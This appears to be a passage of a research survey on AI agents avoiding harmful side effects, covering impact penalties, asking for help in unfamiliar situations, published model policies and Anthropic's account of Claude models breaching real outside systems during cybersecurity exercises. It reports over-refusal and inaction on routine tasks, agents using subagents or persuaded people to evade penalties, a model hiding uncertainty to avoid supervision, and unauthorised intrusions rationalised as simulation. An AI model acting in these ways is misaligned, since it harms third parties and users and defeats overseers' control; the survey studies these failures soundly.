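With a target of 15%, the agent committed about two fifths fewer violations than without a penalty and earned just as much reward. Stricter targets reduced its reward. In a second test, a coding agent sometimes had hidden instructions to add flaws to its work. The share of flawed work that got through also stayed close to the target, though the agent solved fewer problems.

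The zero in the first row is true by definition, because only avoidable violations counted and the default was whichever option had the fewest violations. A language model also judged what was a violation, so its mistakes affect every row. The method needs to observe harm before it can adjust, which is acceptable in a game but not for rare disasters. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

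Although this method has the same form as AUP, it also no longer really penalises the loss of options, because the overseers' scores are direct opinions about honesty, harm and so on. The result is good evidence that the formula can work with language models, but weak evidence that preserving options is what makes agents behave well.

### Effects that matter and effects that don't

Putting opinions about harm into the formula is close to what the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wanted. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, he argues that the original impact penalties are too "syntactic" because they penalise an agent for moving far from a baseline, whether the changes are good or bad. In both conveyor belt examples, an object reaches the end of a belt and is destroyed. People want the sushi eaten and the vase saved, but an agent cannot infer this from the belt's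 motion.

The same problem arises with the photographs on the two desks. Shredding the spare print and shredding the only picture of a dead parent close off much the same options for the robot, so it would receive much the same penalty for each. It would probably be reluctant to shred either, which is better than shredding both, but it would also be reluctant to throw away real rubbish. Reading someone's private letter closes off no options, so the robot would receive no penalty for it.

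Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, so the system prefers the toxic one. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts the plant down and a weak one leaves the preference for toxic waste in place. The system would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air as a free by-product, because that is a change too.

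One reply is that designers can choose extra goals that reflect what people value. Turner and colleagues suggest first training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make things with the factory's equipment. The robot could use what it learned about these goals in every later job, and it would be penalised for anything that made them harder to achieve. This is much less work than penalising each kind of accident separately. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer must then choose goals that cover everything important, and can get this wrong just as with the original reward. Armstrong's charge therefore seems right about random goals but only partly right about chosen ones, which still depend on human judgement but save the designer some of the work of applying it.

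Armstrong proposes that the agent learn from what usually happens in similar places. For example, people often eat the sushi they order, and they rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts. Armstrong expects the first version to be far too conservative, and mentions an AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level.

Lindner and colleagues also describe a problem that gets worse as agents improve. Small actions can have large, unpredictable consequences, such as when a robot's movements eventually alter the weather. An agent with a very accurate model would foresee that almost any action leads to a different future, so a penalty on all differences would stop it from acting. One suggestion is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of two exact courses of events. The weather is unpredictable anyway, so its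 probabilities would hardly change, whereas the chance of a broken vase would rise sharply.

### Getting another agent to do the work

Armstrong raised a different objection in the 2020 post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. AUP and relative reachability measure what one particular agent can do. If that agent builds another agent, called a subagent, it can stand still and incur no penalty while the subagent does the job.

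Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that building a subagent can help an agent get around a penalty for gaining abilities, because the new abilities belong to the subagent. It doesn't help with a penalty for losing abilities, since a vase that the subagent breaks is broken for the agent too. For the workaround to succeed, the agent must not control the subagent once the subagent starts to act, and building it must not incur too large a penalty. Naiff and Goel consider these conditions fairly easy to meet. The agent may not need to build anything if it can persuade a person to do the job.

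The objection is therefore less serious for a wiping robot than for an agent that might gain a lot of power. But it affects the choice of baseline. Stepwise inaction, which solved the problems with both belts, is especially vulnerable because the subagent, once it exists, carries on whether or not its maker acts, so its work becomes part of the baseline. Inaction from the start is harder to exploit, because the subagent would not exist if the agent had never acted.

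A penalty can avoid the subagent problem by measuring the world instead of the agent's abilities. An earlier proposal, which Naiff and Goel also review, would track billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and a stock exchange's closing price, and compare them with the values expected if the agent did nothing. It wouldn't matter who caused a change. But someone would have to choose the facts and decide how much each one matters, which makes the first objection harder to answer.

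### Whose options the penalty preserves

Penalties based on reachability, attainable value or future tasks all measure what the agent could do next, but people can't always do the same things. As Gibson pointed out, a seat for an adult may not be a seat for a child. If a robot moves a vase to a high shelf that only its own arm can reach, it can still use the vase as easily as before, so its penalty is almost zero. But the owner can no longer put flowers in the vase without asking the robot. A robot that locks a cupboard and keeps the code also preserves its own options, though nobody else can open the cupboard.

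The agent's options are sometimes a good substitute for people's, since a smashed vase, for example, is useless to both. Penalising gains in the agent's options as well as losses also protects people's option to switch it off. But the substitute gets worse as the agent's abilities diverge from those of the people around it, because a very capable agent can repair or work around damage that they can't.

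The direct solution is to calculate the penalty from the value that other people can attain. Turner and colleagues mention empathic deep Q-learning, which preserves the value that another agent in the same environment can attain. A household robot would need a model of what each person, including guests it has never met, can do and might want to do. The high shelf would then count as a loss if the robot knew how far its owner can reach.

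If several people are affected, the robot also has to combine their losses. Naiff and Goel suggest counting an action's impact as large if it is large for any one person. For two people A and B, the penalty would be max(d_A, d_B), where d_A and d_B are the impacts on each. They argue that people agree more about how big a change is than about whether it is good, so combining impacts should be easier than combining values. The rule would protect the guest's photograph even if the owner of the house saw no use for it. It would also stop the robot from clearing the hall if one person was attached to a pile of old newspapers there. Lindner and colleagues suggest that, instead of refusing, the agent could treat a large penalty as a sign that it should ask a person what to do.

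## Stopping or asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Unfamiliarity gives an agent another reason to ask for help, even when it can't tell how large its impact would be. A wiping robot that encounters a hearing aid for the first time can be careful with it without knowing what it is, as long as the robot recognises that it has never wiped around anything similar.

Plaut splits default caution into detecting that a situation is new or uncertain and then responding to it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that an agent that can ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) built an early version of this for robots that learn by practice. Their algorithm learns to recognise states that the robot can't get out of by itself, such as after pushing an object off the table. It tries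 to avoid those states and asks for help if the robot ends up in one. Asking for help afterwards suits a laboratory, where someone can put the object back.

### Heaven or hell

An agent that never asks for help can't be sure of avoiding disaster, however well it learns. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem called "heaven or hell". The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to heaven, where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to hell, where it earns 0. It can never leave either place, and nothing in the starting state indicates which action leads where.

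In an unfamiliar situation, the agent can only guess which actions are safe. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try everything and then repeat what went well, but here the agent cannot undo its first try. Any guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption. Researchers often assume that the agent can recover from every error, for example because someone resets the environment from time to time. Others assume that the agent already knows which actions are dangerous or can ask somebody who does.

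Some earlier guarantees measure an agent's success against the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped where all of its remaining actions are equally bad performs perfectly. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and a mentor in the same state, let each follow its own path, and define the agent's regret as the difference between their total rewards. If the agent gets trapped while the mentor reaches a state with lasting high rewards, the regret is almost as large as it can be.

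### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that defers to a mentor in new situations without a separate novelty detector. At each step it works like this:

1. The agent holds many world-models, which are hypotheses about the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. It gives each one a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.
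2. It collects the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
3. It rates each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and chooses the plan with the highest rating.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and estimates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the rating of its own plan by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if every plan has a rating of zero.

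Suppose the wiping robot assigns a weight of 0.70 to a model in which nobody minds a broken vase and 0.27 to one in which breaking it ruins all later reward. Sweeping straight across is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, while a detour is worth 0.8 in both. With β at 0.5, the robot considers only the first model and sweeps straight across. With β at 0.95, it considers both models, rates the sweep at 0.05 and takes the detour.

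If there is no room for a detour, the robot's best plan may be to leave the table dirty, which might be worth 0.1. A mentor who lifted the vase could earn 0.8. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing the random margin uniformly between 0 and 2, which would give the robot a 35% chance of deferring to the mentor at each step. In a familiar room, the robot's plausible models would mostly agree, so the worst case would be close to the expected one and the robot would have little reason to ask.

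Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one earns twice as much as the other, the agent learns to favour that one.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for instance a vase breaking. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

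1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial weight on the true world-model. The number c compares this with its weight on a rival model, which makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until E happens, no evidence can count against the rival. If β is high enough, the rival therefore stays among the models that the agent considers, and any plan that causes E gets a rating of zero.

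The theorem covers every event E that a computer could detect from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory, including disasters its designers never thought of, so nobody has to tell the agent what E is. This is about as close as the theory comes to specifying safe behaviour without listing situations.

The guarantee depends on extreme pessimism, though. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999, so the agent must take into account hypotheses that it considers almost impossible. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the evidence would raise w. In an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), admitted that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah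 compared the idea with impact penalties. He doubted that a method with no information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

Much less pessimism may be enough for some important cases. michaelcohen describes an agent with two explanations for its rewards: they depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. An agent that believed only the second might seize the keyboard. If it takes both seriously, seizing the keyboard has a poor worst case, so it does better to keep its operators happy.

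The agent also cannot be built as described, because it would have to compute with an enormous set of hypotheses. Any practical version would be an approximation and might lose the guarantee.

### Asking when the nearest precedent is too far away

Plaut and colleagues replace the enormous set of hypotheses with a measure of distance. They describe each situation as a point in a space with n dimensions, so that similar situations lie close together. Their agent follows these steps:

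1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on what the mentor has done so far.
2. The agent searches its record of unfamiliar situations for those in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the distance is no more than a threshold ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does and adds the situation to its record.
4. Occasionally it also asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

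Familiarity here depends on the action the agent proposes. A glass table may be familiar enough to wipe but not to put a hot pan on, if the mentor has only put pans on wood.

The proof relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's choice there. Then for any two situations s and s′,

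|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

The left side is how much the chance changes if the agent uses advice from s′ in situation s. The constant L limits how quickly that change can grow with the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.1 and s and s′ are 0.05 apart, using the advice from s′ adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

Under this and some standard technical assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The exponent is less than 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both shrink towards zero. The agent eventually performs nearly as well as its mentor and rarely asks for help, even though some errors are irreparable and nobody resets the environment. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first formal proof of its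 kind for an unknown environment of unlimited size.

How soon this happens depends heavily on n. The table gives the bound after a million steps, with all constant and logarithmic factors set to 1.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Share of a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% |

Describing a household scene takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem allows the robot to ask about nearly everything for a very long time. The bound covers the worst case, and a real agent could probably do better, particularly if it started with recorded examples. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, citing the number of dimensions, the heavy computation and the need to measure distances perfectly.

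### Learning without anyone to ask

A mentor may be busy, slow or absent, so Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without one. At each step, the agent either commits, which means following a policy that already works well in familiar situations, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it commits.

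The agent treats one point in the space of situations as completely familiar and measures how far each new situation is from it. If it expects to make T decisions, it sets a limit at a distance of ln T, which is about 13.8 for a million decisions. It always abstains beyond the limit. It divides the space within the limit into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show with high confidence that committing there does harm, after which it always abstains in that cell.

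The agent therefore learns from mistakes, but only from those with limited losses. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Since this reward is positive at the familiar point, a mistake at distance d loses at most L × d. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret shrinks to zero, measured against the best possible choices instead of a mentor's.

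Two further theorems show why the limit is needed and when it isn't enough. An agent that commits on its first step, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is far from the familiar point, no algorithm succeeds, because the agent has no safe place to start learning. Committing might always earn 1 or might be disastrous, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk. If it always abstains, it may miss a reward of 1 at every step.

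The model's definition of irreparable is also peculiar. The limit grows with T, so an agent that expects to run for longer may take larger risks, and any particular loss falls within the limit if T is large enough. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this. Such a limit seems reasonable for money, but a robot's good average performance over the next ten years won't make up for the loss of its owner's heirloom.

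### Narrow concepts and vetoed plans

Caution can also apply to the concepts that an agent learns. Alignment researchers have proposed conservative concepts, which are simple rules that fit the examples a person gave and include as little else as possible. If someone shows a robot five crumpled receipts that it may throw away, "anything made of paper" fits all five, but "crumpled receipts" is nearly as simple and excludes the photograph on the desk. A related proposal concerns agents that work like the human brain and predict a reward for each part of a plan. Such an agent might give "finishes the table" a score of 0.9 and "knocks over the vase" a score of −0.8. If it averages the scores, the plan gets a slightly positive 0.05. If it uses the lowest score instead, a single low score can veto the plan, and the agent rejects this one. The agent could also treat a large gap between the scores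 as a sign of conflict and ask for help. Doing nothing has to be acceptable by default so that the agent still has an option when it vetoes every plan. Neither idea has been proven to work, and the veto only works if some part of the agent already predicts that a broken vase is bad.

### A coin in the wrong place

Experiments have mostly tested whether agents can detect unfamiliar situations. Several use CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

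In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. The mentor was an expert agent trained with coins in random places, and it chose the action whenever the first agent asked. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

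Five of the methods asked for help when the agent seemed unsure of its next action, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. All five did better than never asking, but worse than asking at random moments. The agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin, which was the only unusual thing in the level.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a standard novelty detector that learns what normal data look like and flags anything else. It did about as well as asking for help at random, even when its input was the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw picture, where a coin takes up very few pixels.

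To find out why, they trained two helpers directly on levels with misplaced coins. This would be cheating in a real deployment, but it shows what a good method could achieve. A helper given the picture asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was in view (6.1% of the time) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin. During training the agent could earn every reward by running right, so it didn't need to represent the coin.

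In later experiments, Plaut and his collaborators changed the rules so that the mentor kept control for the rest of the level. Deep SVDD and another established detector again did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. Two simple methods did better. In one, the agent asked when its most probable action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with the same small probability at every step, regardless of the scene. If that probability is 1%, the agent will have asked in 39% of levels by the 50th step and in 95% by the 300th, so it gets help mainly when a level is taking suspiciously long.

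A rule based on delay works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. A robot that shreds the wrong photograph finishes quickly, so the rule would never trigger. Plaut makes the same point and suggests changing the game so that reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. CoinRun is also only one test, and its agents are tiny compared with current models. Still, it is worrying that standard detectors missed a change that anyone watching would have spotted at once.

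### Telling language models that they may quit

Language models have far more knowledge of the world than a CoinRun agent, so they may be better at recognising a risky situation. The probabilities they assign to their answers also seem to help identify likely errors. Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In chat models, these probabilities were poor estimates of how often the model was right. But they were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and this difference was more reliable in more capable models. A developer could therefore have a model ask for help when its probability falls below a threshold, provided that the pattern also holds for long tasks with many steps.

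For such tasks, Plaut and his colleagues tried the simpler method of telling the agent that it may quit. They tested this on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools. Another language model scores each run separately for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3. Twelve models did every task with three prompts.

The ordinary prompt didn't mention quitting. Adding a sentence that said the agent could stop at any time raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. A longer addition told the agent that it *must* quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Safety rose more in the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, by 0.64 on average, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

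Almost every action carries some risk that can't be completely ruled out, so an agent that took the longer prompt literally would quit almost every task. Helpfulness fell only slightly, which suggests that the models interpreted the prompt sensibly. They may already have been able to recognise many of the risks and only needed permission to act on them.

Plaut points out that the experiment doesn't show whether quitting caused the improvement. A prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting might have worked just as well, and the researchers hadn't yet tested one. They also used a single benchmark and made little effort to find the best wording. A language model did the scoring, which adds some noise. With those reservations, a gain of 0.40 is good for a few lines of text that anyone can add to their own agent.

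### Refusing too much and asking too often

Agents can also be cautious about the wrong things. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks with simulated email, calendars and documents. These services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, which had no bearing on the tasks. When GPT-5.4 ran in an agent program called OpenClaw, it refused 39 runs across 21 tasks because of the warning. In OpenAI's own program, Codex, the same model carried on despite the warning. In 6.8% of its OpenClaw runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberated about routine tasks until it ended up doing nothing.

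Refusals like these can make an agent look safer than it is. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of the six models in the main comparison, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to over-refusal. The warning was unfamiliar, so in a sense default caution worked as intended, even though the warning didn't matter.

Questions also take up people's time. If a robot makes 200 decisions a day and asks about 5% of them, its owner gets ten questions a day, which may already be too many. A person who supervised 100 such robots would get 1,000, or about two a minute throughout an eight-hour day. The questions probably wouldn't arrive evenly. If a website changes its login page, every agent that uses the site finds it unfamiliar on the same morning. Tired supervisors may then approve requests without reading them. In Yan's experiment, even people under no such pressure approved many actions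 that went beyond the agent's instructions.

Plaut accepts that asking for help becomes impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor. He argues that people shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to push some companies to do it anyway. This is one reason he also studies agents that abstain on their own. He concedes that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision, so he sees asking for help as part of training an agent to be aligned rather than as a way to detect misaligned agents.

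### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe for a wiping robot, but not for a car on a motorway. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a distracted passenger might need to take over. A robot that freezes while helping a patient out of bed may drop the patient, and a software agent that quits halfway through moving a database can leave both copies unusable.

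In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining always earns a reward of 0 and is safe by definition. The model might be extended to a car that can't always stop safely by measuring every reward relative to what stopping would earn. But each unnecessary stop in an unfamiliar place could then lose as much reward as a crash, and the theorem guarantees only that such losses become rare on average. Plaut notes that abstaining could mean following a fallback policy that people know to be safe, rather than doing nothing. The car might slow down gradually and pull over, but this policy has to work in the same unfamiliar conditions that trigger it.

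Cohen and Hutter's agent has no special action for stopping. It would compare stopping with driving on and choose whichever had the better worst case, so it wouldn't brake in the fast lane if its plausible models all predicted that braking there would be deadly. But if some plausible model predicts disaster for every option, the agent hands over to the mentor, who has to choose the next action, so the car would need a passenger who is always paying attention.

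It is often better for an agent to ask for help before it starts something it can't safely interrupt. A self-driving car, for example, can ask for help with an unfamiliar weather forecast while it is still parked. While it waits for an answer, an agent could gather information and keep its options open, as long as it can tell which of those actions are harmless.

### Which situations count as similar

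All these methods depend on how the agent represents a situation. In an X-ray example from Plaut and colleagues, a spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good representation would have to place the two spots far apart despite their similar size. Plaut and colleagues say that the agent doesn't need the full representation, only the distance from each new situation to the nearest relevant old one. But those distances still have to be right, which they compare to having a perfect novelty detector, and nobody has one.

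If the glass vase and its acrylic copy look identical to the robot's camera, the distance between the two scenes is zero, and local generalisation requires advice about one to be exactly as safe for the other. If the mentor has pushed the acrylic vase aside with the cloth, the robot will do the same to the glass one without asking. Changing L doesn't help, because L × 0 is always 0. The two photographs on the desks cause the same problem. Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalisation, even when the mentor's behaviour is fairly simple.

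A robot may also ask for help when nothing important has changed, which is less dangerous than failing to ask but more annoying. A vase may look very different in evening light than at noon, so a robot that judges unfamiliarity by comparing pixels would ask about it again. Raising the threshold for asking would reduce these questions, but the robot would then miss more of the differences that matter.

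A pessimistic agent still needs good observations, even though it doesn't need a measure of distance between situations. Cohen and Hutter define an event by the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Their theorem therefore can't protect against a robot binning a cherished photograph if binning a spare print produces the same history. Once the mentor has binned one spare print, the robot has a precedent for binning the photograph.

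Developers could add the missing facts to the representation, such as what an object is made of, how hot it is and who owns it. But each fact adds a dimension, and over a million steps, going from two dimensions to five raises the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help from 10% to 32%. Plaut says it is an open question whether existing novelty detectors measure distance in a suitable space, though in CoinRun they evidently didn't. A distance based on what an agent can do with objects, instead of how they look, might need fewer dimensions, but the distance between the two photographs would still be zero.

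## Developers' written rules for situations their instructions do not cover

A written rule can distinguish the two photographs on the desks, which no measure of distance can do. Under the rule "Ask before you throw away something that may be the only copy", an agent would ask before discarding the parent's picture but could throw away the spare print. The rule also covers .env.old, the password file that coding agents deleted, since the agent only has to suspect that it has the only copy. Companies that build language models publish general guidance in long documents about how their models should behave. Much of this guidance is an instruction to be cautious by default, like the quit prompts that Plaut and his colleagues tried, but it applies to every task.

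### Three published policies

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences. A chain of command determines which instructions apply. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

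The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old. Four of the rules he describes matter most here:

- The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. If the request is unclear, or the user might regret it on reflection, the model should check or offer a safer alternative.
- It should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. This closes, in words, the loophole that subagents open in impact penalties.
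- It should support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it and shut it down.
- It should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

The general rule about controlling and communicating side effects has also changed level. In the previous version it was at "root" level, which only OpenAI can set. It is now at user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this. The change seems reasonable when the user owns whatever is at risk, but less so when it belongs to someone else, such as a guest, although the rules on harm would still apply.

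Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* primarily for its Claude models, and the document describes Claude in terms usually kept for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic presumably hopes that a model with good character would leave the vase alone without needing a rule about side effects. It warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the text. The constitution covers only the company's mainline production models, so an experimental model may fall outside it.

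Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The code is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and was still asking for feedback, so its models' behaviour can't yet show whether the rule works.

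### Intent, authority and reversibility

The policies ask models to be careful on different grounds, and OpenAI's rules about checking depend on the user's intent. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. An agent that was guessing about .env.old would therefore ask before deleting it, but nothing in the rule would alert an agent that was wrongly sure the file was rubbish. OpenAI cannot fix this by having the model work out what people would want if they knew better, because it warns in the new Spec against substituting the model's private judgement for the user's.

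Microsoft's rule about failing tasks applies only when someone with authority has set a limit. Suppose the wiping robot's owner has told it never to touch the vase, and there is a stain underneath. The robot should leave the stain and report that it couldn't finish. It doesn't need to guess how the owner would weigh a clean table against a small risk to the vase, because the owner has already decided. The rule usually doesn't help with a guest's photograph, because nobody with authority has set a limit for it.

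A rule could also depend on reversibility, as impact penalties do. "Confirm before doing anything that nobody can undo" would protect the photograph regardless of who gave the order or what they intended. Like those penalties, this rule wouldn't stop the robot from reading a private letter. A model that relies on character could in principle weigh intent, authority and reversibility together, but its decisions would be harder to predict and harder for an outsider to check.

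These rules don't need a list of situations, but the model itself has to recognise when it is guessing, when a limit applies or when an action is permanent, because writing a rule into a policy document doesn't ensure that it will.

There is little public evidence of how often models manage this. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Its published compliance tests cover only text conversations. It uses separate internal tests for agentic settings, where most side effects would occur. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases.

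### Security tests that reached real systems

Some much more detailed evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model has to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet available. The prompts also did not name the systems in scope or limit where the model could look.

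The incidents comprised seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and involved four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. The models also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic adds to released products. Still, the incidents are a good test of default caution because no one had foreseen the situation and the prompts contained false information about it.

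### Evidence that the models explained away

Mythos 5 went furthest. It made a harmful upload to a public website, which affected 15 outside systems, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. At one point it wrote that the website's bot protection seemed like a sign of the real internet. In its next step it wrote that the upload would not be okay on the real internet, but concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated.

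Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Its researchers took the replies that the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the replies likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise such evidence, but rarely did so in the middle of a long task that it was trying to finish.

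The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the surroundings were real. The model then said the surroundings might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to make the upload in 22% of replays.

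When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it fell back on certainty that its surroundings were simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, which is still high when the possible harm is to a stranger's systems.

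The replays and follow-up questions have three weaknesses: small changes in wording affected the answers, language models did much of the grading, and a replay starts from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved. These matter less for comparisons between conditions, such as the one in which stated belief changed a great deal but behaviour didn't.

The internal research model did better in one respect, since it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that a replica of the entire internet was more plausible than a configuration error. Later it realised that its target had no connection to the exercise, and it stopped. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

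### What the models took to be in scope

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. It almost never questioned this assumption. It treated being able to reach a system as permission, as agents did in the experiments on actions that are possible but unauthorised.

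When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. So the model could apply a rule about authority once clues put that authority in doubt. The original prompt contained no such clues, and the model didn't raise the issue on its own.

This case also exposes a gap in the wording of OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects rather than all effects. The difference hardly matters for Mythos 5, because the systems its upload affected were not part of its task. But Opus 4.7 was working on the assumption that the real company was its assigned target. Under that assumption, the damage was the task rather than a side effect, so a model could make the same mistake while fully complying with the rule.

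### Whether the rule or the reading was at fault

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), mostly blamed the set-up, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It suggested that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. On this view, the models followed their instructions under a false but understandable belief, and the remedy is better instructions.

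The September assessment withdrew part of that. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

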